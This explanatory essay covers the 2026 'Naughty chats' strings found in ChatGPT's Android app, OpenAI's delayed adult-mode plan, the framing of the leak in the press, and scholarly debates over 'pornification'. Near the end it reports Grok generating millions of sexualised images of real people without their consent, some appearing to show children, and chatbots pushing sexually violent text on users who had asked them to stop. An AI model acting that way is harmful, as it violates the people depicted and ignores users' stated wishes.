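# Pornification and Companion AI in the Coverage of ChatGPT's "Naughty Chats" Leak

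## What was found in the ChatGPT app, and the plan behind it

ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, had about 800 million users a week in early 2026, according to a news report on LexisNexis. On 26 February 2026, the technology site Android Authority reported that the Android version of the app contained text for a setting called "Naughty chats", which users could not yet see. The article, *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification* (2026), linked the setting to a plan OpenAI had announced four months earlier to let adults who had proved their age have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Most people call this plan adult mode.

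The feature never reached the public. Android Authority and Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed it in March 2026 and put it on hold indefinitely later that month. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, still gave no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

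### What an APK teardown can show

An APK (Android package) is the file an Android phone uses to install an app. It is a compressed archive containing the app's code, icons, screen layouts and strings, which are the short pieces of text on buttons, menus and settings pages. Developers usually keep the strings separate from the code so that translators can work on them, and this also makes the strings easy to read for anyone who opens the archive.

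In an APK teardown, someone looks for signs of unreleased features by unpacking a new version of an app's APK file and comparing its contents with those of an older version. Android Authority printed a plus sign before each of its three ChatGPT strings, which usually marks a line added in the newer version. Several sites do teardowns routinely. AndroidSage's *ChatGPT Gets AMOLED Theme, New Features in Latest Beta Update (APK Breakdown)* (2025), for instance, is part of a regular series on popular apps.

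Companies often add a feature's text and screens to an app well before they release the feature. They keep the screens hidden, then switch them on from their own servers, perhaps for staff or a small share of users, without notifying the public. The release notes for this version, which the download site APKMirror keeps under *What's new in ChatGPT 1.2026.055*, list only "Minor Fixes and Improvements". That line is too standard in app updates to suggest concealment, but it confirms that OpenAI had not announced the setting.

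A teardown is good evidence that a certain text was in a certain version of an app, since anyone with the same file can check. It is much weaker evidence of what the company will release. A string can be a placeholder or a leftover from a design the company has already dropped, and it doesn't show when a feature will launch. Android Authority warned in its own article that predicted features "may not make it to a public release".

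The language model that writes ChatGPT's replies runs on OpenAI's servers, and the APK contains only the app the user types into. The APK therefore could not have shown how explicit the replies would be, or whether OpenAI had a model ready to write them.

### The strings in version 1.2026.055

The first of the three strings is the setting's name, "Naughty chats". It shows that someone at OpenAI had given the setting a label, in a rather jokey tone, though a label is very easy to change before a launch. None of the three strings contains the words "adult mode" or "erotica", so the link to the wider plan is an inference, but a fairly safe one given the matching age limit, subject and timing.

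The second string is the description a user would have seen: "This setting lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language, when you ask." "Setting" means a menu option separate from the ordinary chatbot, though the string doesn't show whether it would be on by default. The string mentions only language, with no reference to pictures, video, a character or a relationship. "Spicier" is vague and could cover swearing and innuendo as well as full sexual description. Android Authority took the setting to remove some "language and behavioral guardrails", but the strings directly support only the part about language.

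"When you ask" adds a second condition. Even with the setting on, ChatGPT was supposed to use such language only if the user requested it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the same thing in October 2025, when he wrote in a reply that users "won't get it unless you ask for it". PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) quoted the reply at the time. The match suggests that the design had stayed close to his description, but the string does not show whether the model would have kept to it in long conversations.

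The description ends with the age limit, "Available to users 18+ only", and the third string, "some settings require age verification", concerns enforcement. That string refers to settings in general and names neither Naughty chats nor a method of checking age, but given the age limit, it very probably covers the new setting. Android Authority thought that OpenAI would rely on its age-prediction software, with a selfie check for adults it had misjudged, but conceded that there were "no direct clues".

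### Companion AI

Companion AI came up alongside sex from the start. The term means chatbots that companies design, or people use, for a continuing friendship or romance. The app Replika offers each user a single artificial friend or partner to name and customise. Character.AI hosts a large number of invented personalities, many created by users. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, includes Ani, an animated anime-style woman who flirts with paying subscribers.

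The definition covers both design and use because people may use a chatbot in ways it wasn't designed for. In *Dating chatbot expert*, Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien (2025) cited research by Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, that counted about 29 million active users of chatbots built specifically for romantic or sexual bonding. That figure leaves out Character.AI and everyone who treats a general-purpose chatbot as a friend or lover, so it is a lower bound on companion use as a whole. Use can also differ from design in products built for companionship. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion service Nomi, told O'Brien that his chatbots were not designed for sex, but that users who begin with a platonic relationship may find it turning romantic.

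Some people were already using ChatGPT as a companion by October 2025, although it wasn't designed as one. At the time, as O'Brien noted, OpenAI was pitching its paid subscriptions mostly for professional work.

### The plan, from May 2024 to February 2026

OpenAI had been discussing sexual content in public for almost two years before the leak, beginning with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft on 8 May 2024. One of the draft's six rules was not to respond with NSFW ("not safe for work") content. But in a comment in the same draft, quoted by The Hindu, OpenAI said it was looking into "whether we can responsibly provide" such content where the user's age allowed it, both in ChatGPT and in the API, the service through which other companies build on its models.

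OpenAI's definition of NSFW included profanity and extreme gore as well as erotica. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that the company wanted to start a conversation about whether it should always ban erotic text and nude images (Michigan Public, 2024). Jang ruled out deepfakes and denied that OpenAI was "trying now to create AI porn". A spokesperson repeated the denial to Quartz the next day, but defended carefully exploring "conversations about sexuality in age-appropriate contexts".

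OpenAI released the next version on 12 February 2025. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described the update as strengthening users' freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) replaced the broad rule against NSFW content with a narrower one against erotica, extreme gore and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, with exceptions for "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate".

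How much this allowed is arguable. Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'* relayed Ars Technica's interpretation that the revision permitted erotica in appropriate contexts, and the exception for creative work gives that some support. But in OpenAI's own example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model may refuse or write the story without the explicit parts, but including them breaks the rule. So whatever the exceptions allowed, the model was still not supposed to fulfill an ordinary request for erotica, and the "grown-up mode" in Slashdot's headline did not yet exist.

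The phrase came from a comment beside the rule. OpenAI wrote there that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first draft, and that it was now looking into "how to let developers and users generate erotica" and gore where the user's age allowed it, while still prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. In May 2024 the company had been exploring *whether* to do this, so the change to *how* nine months later, though small, is the clearest sign before October 2025 that OpenAI was leaning towards yes.

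On 14 October 2025, Altman promised in a post on X what OpenAI had until then been exploring. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax the restrictions in most cases. Two changes were to follow, on different schedules.

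The first change was a new version of ChatGPT, due within weeks, with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, an earlier model. It would sound very human or "act like a friend", "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). The second change was due in December, once OpenAI had extended its age checks. Under what Altman called the principle to "treat adult users like adults", ChatGPT would then allow more, "like erotica for verified adults".

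Altman announced a friendlier personality and erotica in the same post, but he restricted only the erotica to verified adults. The friendlier personality was also to come sooner. Readers understandably conflated the two because they were announced together.

Critics including the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, reacted quickly, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune. Altman replied the next day that his post had blown up "on the erotica point" more than he had expected, and that erotica was "just one example" of giving adults more freedom. He compared the policy to R-rated films and added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". His reply defended the principle but gave no further detail about the product. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like Us All to Be Grown-Ups* noted that nobody outside the company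 knew whether "erotica" meant text alone or images too. Gizmodo had asked OpenAI but had not yet received an answer. The word "language" in the February strings is a partial answer to that question.

Observers disagreed about how new the policy was. PinkNews called the announcement a stark change, while Malwarebytes' *NSFW ChatGPT?* (2025) traced the policy back through the February revision to May 2024 and concluded that it was not a sudden change. The written record better supports Malwarebytes, since Altman's announcement added only a commitment and a target month.

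In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, nearly two weeks after the first post, OpenAI (2025) still barred erotica and still said it was exploring how to allow it. In February, the ban and the rules on privacy and hateful content had all been labelled "Platform", the highest level of authority, which neither developers nor users can override. By October, the ban was labelled "System", while the other rules were labelled "Root". OpenAI uses "system" for messages that it adds to a conversation itself. The new label may therefore have left the company free to lift the ban for some users and not others, as an adults-only setting would require, though the label alone does not prove that this was the purpose.

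In December, OpenAI postponed adult mode instead of releasing it. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s ‘Adult Mode’ Is Coming in 2026* reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters at a briefing on the GPT-5.2 model that the feature would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* reported that the company wanted to get better at predicting users' ages first and was still in the early stages of testing the software.

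By late February 2026 OpenAI had begun to roll out age prediction, the step that Simo had put before the launch. The strings turned up about five weeks before the end of the quarter she had named. An unreleased, age-restricted setting for adult language is roughly what you would expect to find in the app at that point in the schedule.

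## How the code strings became a story about pornification

Most of what other outlets published about Naughty chats between 26 and 28 February 2026 is based on Android Authority's short article, either directly or through another outlet's rewrite. The article consists of the three strings, some background on age checks and Altman's promises, and a fair amount of interpretation. The word "pornification" appears once, in its headline.

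The sites that picked up the story were mostly small or specialised, and several got details wrong. Their articles are useful for studying how people wrote about the leak, but they are unreliable sources on the feature itself.

### What Android Authority added to the strings

In its headline, Android Authority presented a prediction as fact, writing that the setting "is the first step towards its pornification", with no "could" or "may". A first step implies more steps in the same direction, and three lines about adult language can't establish that. The menu label, from February 2026, also came too late to be the first step. The article itself mentions Altman's comments of October 2025, and OpenAI had publicly raised the idea as early as May 2024.

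Below the headline, Android Authority's article varies in how certain it sounds. It says the feature "could do exactly what you think it will", then that it "will remove" some of ChatGPT's guardrails, then that there is "a good chance" it would use age prediction. The article never explains what it means by pornification. Scholars use the word for a broad change in culture, and the article doesn't connect a settings menu to such a change. It mentions "erotica" and "adult-themed language" but never uses the word "pornography". Readers therefore had to decide whether the headline predicted dirty talk on request, explicit pictures or a business built on sex.

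Android Authority's opening paragraph starts with people who ask a chatbot which perfume to buy without smelling it, then moves on to people who use chatbots for "their emotional needs", treating them "as their friend or worse, a romantic partner". The words "or worse" rank romance with a chatbot below friendship with one, and suggest that the friendship isn't very healthy either. The article gives no reason for this ranking, but many readers probably shared the feeling and didn't need one.

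From there, Android Authority inferred that OpenAI wants ChatGPT "to be more than just friends with its users". The inference has a few steps, and they are not equally strong:

- Some people already treat ChatGPT as a friend or partner. This is true, and O'Brien had reported it for the Associated Press the previous October.
- OpenAI has "previously shown interest in leaning into this equation". Android Authority cited nothing for this. The likeliest basis is Altman's promise of a friendlier personality, which he had kept separate from erotica.
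- The strings are a sign of the same interest. Nothing in their wording supports this.

The phrase "more than just friends" makes the last step seem smaller than it is. Between two people it usually implies both love and sex, so a writer can move from one to the other without arguing for the connection. With a chatbot, either can easily occur without the other. A user might ask ChatGPT for a filthy limerick and close the app, or fall in love with a chatbot that never swears. Explicit language might still draw users into a relationship, but Android Authority didn't address whether it would.

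So the article contains two complaints, one about pornography and one about companionship, and a reader could accept either without the other.

Towards the end of its article, Android Authority wondered what "shenanigans" people would come up with and added, "surely this feature won't be misused, right? RIGHT?" The joke leaves readers to imagine the misuse. Teenagers might get past the age check, or users might write sexual stories about real people. Adults might also use the setting as intended, which is hard to call misuse. The joke also shifts the blame to users, whereas until then the article had presented OpenAI as the one doing something questionable.

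The article ends by warning that the feature might never ship, which proved correct. But the warning is a general note about teardowns that doesn't mention ChatGPT or Naughty chats, and it comes right after a promise to keep readers updated about the feature's "public rollout". Anyone who read only the headline in a news feed would have seen the forecast but not the warning.

Android Authority doesn't always write about teardowns this way. In August, it reported another unreleased ChatGPT feature under the headline *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (Oberoi and AssembleDebug, 2026), which includes the "could" that the February headline lacked. The subject may explain the difference, since a headline writer can do more with sex than with a privacy lock, but two headlines are too few to be sure.

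Android Authority also kept joking. In March, it titled its report on the delay *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) and told readers underneath that their naughty chats would have to wait. Beside that headline, the February one looks more like a tease than considered cultural criticism. It still contained a prediction, and readers could fairly take it as one.

### How other outlets retold it

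The technology site UNILAD Tech kept the word but changed its meaning slightly. Android Authority had used it in a prediction of its own, while UNILAD Tech reported "fears" of pornification without naming anyone who had them. The Reddit comments it quoted are weak evidence of such fears, because the commenters disagreed and a few comments chosen by a news site can't show how common a view is.

Most of the other outlets dropped the word. NewsBytes and the technology site Dataconomy were both largely neutral. In Dataconomy's *ChatGPT’s adult mode to be called “Naughty Chats”*, Çıtak (2026) described "a significant shift in OpenAI's content policies" that would bring ChatGPT into line with competitors, and mentioned neither pornography nor romance. TechBriefly ran a very similar article, adding only that some of those competitors "have been criticized for lacking sufficient guardrails". This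 criticism of OpenAI's rivals is the closest either article comes to a moral judgement.

These articles were neutral in tone but inaccurate. Dataconomy wrote that the feature was "strictly opt-in and disabled by default", but the strings don't show what the default is. Çıtak also wrote that Altman "confirmed" that the mode would not activate unless a user requested it, which makes Altman's four-month-old reply on social media sound like a response to the leak. TechBriefly wrote that OpenAI "stated" this, although it then quoted Altman and gave the year.

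A guess about the age check was also repeated as fact. Android Authority had guessed, reasonably, that age prediction and a selfie check would control access. A day later, Çıtak wrote that this process "is required to access the adult-themed features".

TechBriefly also wrote that OpenAI had "not announced a timeline for the feature's public release". That may be strictly true of the Naughty chats setting, but Simo had set a first-quarter target for adult mode, and the quarter had about a month left. Readers would have thought the plan was vaguer than it was.

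Besides their tone, the two articles share the phrases "erotica-friendly mode" and "teen experience", and both report that nobody can activate the feature yet. None of this is in Android Authority's article, although Çıtak credits Android Authority with the point about activation. Either one site borrowed from the other or both worked from a third report.

The end of the TechBriefly article suggests that there was a third report. It describes Ziff Davis, a media company that sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in April 2025, as the parent company of Android Authority, and in the next sentence as the parent company of the technology magazine PCMag. PCMag does belong to Ziff Davis and discloses the lawsuit when it writes about OpenAI. Somebody may have rewritten a PCMag report and attached its disclosure to the wrong outlet, which would explain the mistake. This is a guess, but it is a reason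 not to count Dataconomy and TechBriefly as two independent readings of the strings.

*ChatGPT's Android App Hints at Future 'Naughty Chats' Feature* (2026), a gentic.news article that the site labels "AI-Generated", credits the discovery to an account called @kimmonismus and never mentions Android Authority. It also gives the app version as 1.2024.171 instead of 1.2026.055. ChatGPT's version numbers appear to combine the year and the day of the year. If so, 1.2026.055 dates from 24 February 2026, two days before Android Authority's report, and 1.2024.171 dates from June 2024. According to a note at the bottom, the article has "multiple verified sources" and was checked against a database of more than 4,300 entities, but it names only @kimmonismus as a source.

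Yet gentic.news handled the forecast better than Android Authority's headline, describing the strings as "a signal of potential future direction, not an imminent product change". It also listed uses adults might have for the setting, such as fiction, role-play and frank discussion of sexuality and health, which Android Authority, Dataconomy and TechBriefly all left out. Few people probably saw the article, as its page counter showed 130 views.

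### The companion reading in Taiwan

KOCPC (King of Computer Media), a Taiwanese technology site, published the retelling that took companionship most seriously. In the English version of the article, *Want to chat with ChatGPT about more “playful” topics?*, Claire (2026) followed Android Authority's opening closely enough to keep the mention of perfume, but left out the words "or worse". Claire wrote that people treat chatbots as friends, "or going further" expect them to act as intimate partners, describing a difference of degree without passing judgement on it.

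The claim about OpenAI became firmer even as the judgement softened. Android Authority had written that the company had "shown interest" in the emotional side of chatbots. Claire wrote that OpenAI had "previously stated publicly" that it hoped ChatGPT could build "deeper interactive relationships with users". The article quotes no such statement, so readers could not check the claim from it. It reproduces the beginning of Altman's October 2025 post, but the excerpt covers mental health and restrictions and stops before the passage about acting like a friend. Claire also presented Android Authority's own guess about age prediction as something "widely speculated".

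Claire wrote that emotional companionship from an AI is "not inherently bad", but that a gradual move towards "ambiguous or even adult-oriented" exchanges would raise ethical, legal and social questions. "Ambiguous" is probably a literal translation of the Chinese *àimèi*, which can also mean flirtatious. Android Authority, by contrast, had objected to the romance and joked about the sex.

She asked whether AI will affect relationships between people, whether users will misuse it, and how platforms should set up safety mechanisms. These questions are more substantive than "right? RIGHT?", but she left them open and cited no research or experts. She also left out the warning that the feature might never launch, and wrote instead that "it shouldn't be too long" before people saw it. KOCPC's page still has that sentence, although it is marked as updated on 5 August 2026, more than four months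 after OpenAI put adult mode on hold.

No traceable article from those three days explicitly describes Naughty chats as a way to make ChatGPT a more emotional digital partner. The closest phrases are Android Authority's "more than just friends" and Claire's "deeper interactive relationships". Claire clearly worked from Android Authority's text or a translation of it, so the interpretation of the leak as a move toward AI companionship may well come from one paragraph in Android Authority.

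### Comparing the articles with Entman's account of framing

Researchers who study the news have a standard way of describing differences like these. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complained that people used the word "frame" loosely and proposed a definition. To frame something, in his account, is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular understanding of the matter. A frame can do up to four things:

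- define a problem,
- say what or who is causing it,
- pass moral judgement,
- recommend a remedy.

Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them for "atheistic aggression" and commended American support for the other side. He added that a frame need not do all four, and that many sentences in a news report do none of them.

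To show that selection matters, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72% chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22% chose it. The experiment shows that a description can change people's choices while the facts stay the same, though a headline is unlikely to have such a clean effect because news articles differ in much more than wording.

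The table applies the four functions to three articles about the leak.

| Article | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority, 26 February | ChatGPT is becoming pornographic (headline) and a romantic partner (opening) | OpenAI, following Altman's "vision"; users, in the joke about misuse | Romance with a chatbot is "worse" than friendship | None; mentions the age limit and likely age checks |
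| Çıtak, 27 February | None stated; a "significant shift" in policy | OpenAI's decision, in a market where rivals allow more | None stated | None needed, since consent and age checks are part of the design |
| Claire, 28 February | Flirtatious or sexual chats might affect human relationships, or people might misuse them | OpenAI's wish for "deeper" relationships; people seeking an emotional outlet | Companionship is acceptable; its sexual turn is doubtful | Safety mechanisms, raised only as a question |

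Filling in the cells takes some judgement. Entman would probably have said that Çıtak's article has a frame, although its row is nearly empty and one could argue that it has none. He argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still leave most readers with one dominant interpretation. Here the interpretation is that a company is changing a product and has taken care of the risks. That interpretation depends heavily on the claim that the setting was off by default, which is the least supported part of the article.

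Android Authority's row is full except for the remedy. A reader convinced by the headline wouldn't learn whether OpenAI should drop the feature, check ages more strictly or carry on. The warning at the end of the article does little to change the frame. Entman distinguished "including scattered oppositional facts" from challenging a dominant frame, and a standard note at the foot of the page is an example of the former. To challenge the headline, Android Authority would have had to give similar prominence to the possibility that nothing would come of the strings.

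Entman also held that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, and the three articles have the same omissions. None mentions that OpenAI had been discussing erotica in its published rules since May 2024, or that it had already postponed the launch once. Leaving out that history makes the strings look like a sudden turn, whether the writer calls it pornification or a policy shift, rather than a late and fairly predictable stage of a slow plan. The articles also quote no critics, researchers or people who wanted the feature, and none mentions asking OpenAI for comment.

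A single word can sometimes convey a whole frame. Entman took this point from the sociologist William Gamson, whose example was "affirmative action". Once such a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood. "Pornification" might have become such a term for adult mode, but among the retellings only UNILAD Tech adopted it. Android Authority also dropped the word from its later headlines. When OpenAI shelved the plan, the site ran *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), which used "adult mode" in its text.

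"Adult mode" is much closer to OpenAI's own language about a "grown-up mode" and treating adults like adults. It also frames the plan, by emphasizing the user's age over sex and attachment. This limited evidence suggests that the company's description of the plan spread further than its critics' did.

The three articles show that writers drew quite different problems from the same strings. Three articles are too few to establish which version was most common, especially since they weren't chosen at random and all seem to derive from one report. A proper study would collect the coverage systematically, in more than one language, and have at least two people fill in the table separately and compare their answers. It would also have to ask readers how they interpreted the coverage, since, as Entman warned, finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" that it influences what the audience thinks.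 The only reader reactions in these articles came from Reddit users whom UNILAD Tech chose to quote.

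## What pornification means and whether it fits written erotica

Android Authority never explained what it meant by "pornification", but journalists and scholars had been arguing about the word for about twenty years. The American journalist Pamela Paul published the book *Pornified* in September 2005 and summarised it for a US Senate hearing two months later. In *Testimony of Pamela Paul* (2005), she described a pornified culture as one where pornography's "values, aesthetics and standards" had "trickled down" to ordinary films, pop songs and television.

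Paul interviewed more than 100 people for the book, about 80% of them men and all of them heterosexual, and conceded that the interviews couldn't represent all Americans. She also commissioned a nationally representative poll, but the answers she cited from it were mostly opinions. For instance, half of Americans (58% of women and 37% of men) said that pornography demeaned women. Such answers are decent evidence of what people thought about pornography but poor evidence of its effect on the culture.

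Paul's argument is also hard to apply to a chatbot that writes. She objected to pornography partly because it "involves looking at women but not interacting with them", which reduces a woman to her body. A user of adult mode would have been interacting, though with software, and would have had nobody to look at. Paul also treated erotica as separate from pornography, and thought surveys exaggerated how many women went online for sex because they counted erotica and dating sites. But she was writing long before chatbots could write sex scenes, so she had no reason to consider them.

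Scholars often used the longer word "pornographication", which Attwood (2006), in *Sexed up*, credited to the media scholar Brian McNair. McNair wrote in 1996 that the imagery of pornography had become commonplace in art and popular culture. He also argued that the "pornosphere", the stock of explicit material, was growing and becoming easier to reach. He saw much of this as progress because it let more people take part in public talk about sex. Feminist critics disagreed. Judith Williamson called the joky sexual imagery of the time "sexism with an alibi". Attwood thought McNair and his critics had both been too quick to simplify, but McNair's use of the word shows that an academic could use it without meaning it as a complaint.

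*Pornification* (Paasonen, Nikunen and Saarenmaa, 2007) collects studies of how pornography spreads through other media. From the start, it treats technology as part of that process, along with changes in how the media depict sex and in how visible sexual cultures are. On that account, it is at least reasonable to study a new machine for producing sexual text under the heading of pornification.

Three years later, the British media scholar Clarissa Smith argued in *Pornographication* (2010) that the word had probably outlived its usefulness. Her Google search for it returned 28,700 hits, including pages lamenting the pornification of politics, of Britain and of teen life. She praised the care that Paasonen and her co-editors had taken, but found Paul less careful. Her main objection was that people used the word both to describe a change and to explain it. If a writer says that a music video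 looks like pornography because the culture is pornified, there seems to be no reason to ask who made it or why. Smith also thought the word had become so tied to worry and calls for regulation that it shut out other explanations.

In *Conceptualizing Pornographication*, Meagan Tyler and Kaye Quek (2016) agreed that the term was unclear but wanted to sharpen it instead of dropping it. As feminist critics of pornography, they objected that people confused pornographication with sexualisation, the much broader spread of sexual imagery. They argued that this confusion hid the role of the pornography industry and drew attention away from possible harm to adult women. Their argument is a useful test for the ChatGPT story because OpenAI was apparently planning adult mode without help from that industry.

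### Three meanings, tested against adult mode

People who use the word may be claiming any of three things:

- Explicit content appears in a product that used to exclude it.
- The style of pornography spreads into things that are not pornography, such as pop songs or election coverage.
- Sexual content becomes a way for a company or an industry to make money.

If explicit content is enough for something to count as pornified, adult mode would have qualified. The leaked description was vague, but Altman had said "erotica" and OpenAI's spokesperson later said "smut". This meaning is too broad to be very informative about ChatGPT, because it would also cover every video recorder and web browser, and any public library with an erotic novel on its shelves.

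Paul's "trickled down" claim is mostly about style, and it concerns people who haven't gone looking for pornography. The essay *Rhymes with Blunt* (2011), for example, traces pornographic metaphors, images and stories through broadcast journalism, viral videos and online commentary on the 2008 American presidential campaign, with particular attention to Hillary Clinton and Sarah Palin. Anyone following the election could have come across this material.

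OpenAI designed Naughty chats to prevent this kind of spread. ChatGPT was to use such language only on request, so someone using it to fix a spreadsheet should never have seen any. The design could have failed, but any spread would have been unintended. To show that pornographic style was spreading through ChatGPT, a researcher would need to compare its ordinary conversations before and after the launch, which is impossible because the feature never launched.

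Pornographic style could also have turned up in the erotica itself. Attwood's article opens with a woman who, while typing a sexual exchange with a stranger online, notices that she has lifted a phrase from a porn film she can't remember. A language model learns from existing text and might well pick up stock phrases and situations from pornography too. This would be a fair criticism of the writing, but a much smaller one than the headline implied.

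Paul gave the Senate examples of sexual business models. Snowboard makers sold boards with pictures of Playboy bunnies and porn performers. She also quoted Wendy Seltzer, an advocate for online civil liberties, who said that free pornography "just whets their appetite for more" and leads people to paid services. The ChatGPT strings contain no mention of a price, a subscription or a free sample. Gizmodo found it reasonable to suspect that OpenAI wanted a share of the porn industry's income, but that motive would not show that the company had built its business around sex. For that, erotica would have to bring in a good part of the revenue, or OpenAI would have to design the product to sell more erotica.

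On the evidence available in February 2026, then, "pornification" was accurate only in its weakest sense.

### Smut, erotica or pornography

In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported new details of the plan. According to Engadget's summary, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, users could have lewd conversations with ChatGPT but not get explicit pictures, sound or video from it. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that this made the output "smut rather than pornography". In *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, Tangermann thought the company was comparing the output to the content of romance novels, and described this as an attempt to "control the narrative".

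OpenAI had been distancing itself from the word "pornography" for almost two years. In May 2024, *OpenAI Is Open To AI-Generated Erotica…but Not 'Porn'* (Brown, 2024) noted the awkward contrast between the company's draft rules, which raised the possibility of allowing sexual content, and its spokesperson's statement that "We have no intention to create AI-generated pornography." Brown suggested that OpenAI didn't want to seem puritanical but feared the backlash. When NPR asked Joanne Jang of OpenAI about images that people might call porn, she answered more frankly than the spokesperson had, saying, "Depends on your definition of porn" (Michigan Public, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*, 2024).

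Gizmodo also objected to OpenAI's preferred word, "erotica", calling it a "vague term without a technical or legal definition" that people use when they want sexual art to sound more worthwhile than porn. Even *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on the company's forum that demanded an adult mode, asked what ChatGPT considered erotica to be.

But "pornography" isn't much more precise. In 1964, US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and said that he knew it when he saw it. The word also applies to writing. It comes from the Greek for writing about prostitutes, and Alliston points out in *Pornography* that before photography existed, Rousseau referred to books that people "read with one hand."

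Most ways of separating smut from pornography don't help OpenAI much. Explicitness doesn't separate them, because a romance novel can describe sex in as much detail as a film shows it. Literary quality is a matter of taste, and partly of class. Attwood noted that publishers distinguished literary erotica, which was popular with women, from pornography by its literary style and by selling it in "smart bookshops". By that standard, a paragraph that counts as erotica in a paperback could count as pornography on a website.

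The difference between text and images is easier to apply. Weatherbed noted in *OpenAI's adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic* that British law also uses it, requiring age checks for pornographic images but not for written erotica. Even so, the illustration in her article is captioned "So when exactly is smut considered porn?"

A simpler objection is that most people would call written erotica porn anyway. Some did. Brown recorded that in 2024 The Guardian wrote of "AI-generated pornography" and Wired of "AI Porn", though images were still a possibility then. The campaign group NCOSE (2025) described erotica as "written sexually graphic content or pornography". Others used OpenAI's word, "erotica", including the Observer in the headline of Clarke (2026), *ChatGPT's erotica rollout raises concerns over safety and ethics*. These headlines and press statements are too few to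 show what most people would call it.

Research suggests that whether people call something porn doesn't depend only on how explicit it is. *Elusive Porn* (Paasonen, 2025) draws on 31 interviews with users of Alastonsuomi, a Finnish gallery where people post nude pictures of themselves. Almost half never used the word "porn" when they talked about the site, although Paasonen says most of its pictures would easily count. Those who did use the word said the site differed from commercial porn because it felt more personal and they had contact with other users. Paasonen concludes that the category is "elastic, contradictory, and situational". If she is right, some users of adult mode would have called the results porn and others a story or a private game, whatever OpenAI's spokesperson said.

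"Text only" was the useful part of the March announcement, because a reader who saw "pornification" in a headline might have wrongly expected pictures. The word "smut" could have been just as misleading to readers who took it to mean something mild.

### Grok and the people in the pictures

The limit to text mattered more after many users of X, Musk's social network, asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in real photographs that winter. The feature that let them alter photographs launched on 29 December 2025. According to SpaceDaily, typical requests were "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", and several countries banned Grok in response. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported that only paying users could use the feature from 9 January, and that further limits on undressing people followed on 14 January.

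*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, also counted images of men and children and estimated a total of about 3 million in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the centre sampled 20,000 images, used AI to help class 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made.

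The centre also estimated that 23,000 of the images, about half a percent of the total, appeared to show children. That estimate probably depends on around a hundred pictures in the sample, so it is less certain than the overall figure. These numbers are estimates of images rather than victims, though even a small fraction of 3 million would be many people. One person may appear in many images, some images may show people who don't exist, and "sexualised" can cover a bikini as well as a nude.

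The person who typed the request to Grok agreed to the result by asking for it, but did so without the consent of the woman in the photograph. The main safeguard in the Naughty chats description, that the user must ask first, also protects only the user.

A story about two invented people on a train uses no photograph or performer, so there is nobody whose permission the writer could have sought. An altered photograph shows a real, recognisable person and can look like a record of something that happened. On X, it could also appear in public, where the person's friends and employer might see it. Tangermann reported that OpenAI limited adult mode to text to keep non-consensual sexual images off the platform. That is a stronger reason for the limit than the distinction between smut and pornography.

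A user could still ask for a sexual story about a classmate or colleague and send it to her, or to everyone she knows. Tiffany Li, a law professor who has studied deepfakes, told NPR that text-based abuse can be harmful but is "not as direct or as invasive", and gave romance scams as a possible misuse. Her comparison seems right for most cases, although a believable false account of a real person could do serious damage without a picture.

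A chatbot can also produce sexual content that the user hasn't consented to. NCOSE said that other chatbots had pushed sexually violent writing on users who had asked them to stop. Adult mode would therefore have needed a reliable way for users to stop sexual content, as well as a rule about when it could begin. According to Weatherbed, OpenAI was also finding it hard to lift the ban on erotica while still blocking scenes of child abuse or non-consensual sex. Such scenes may involve no real person, so blocking them needs a justification other than the consent of the people depicted.

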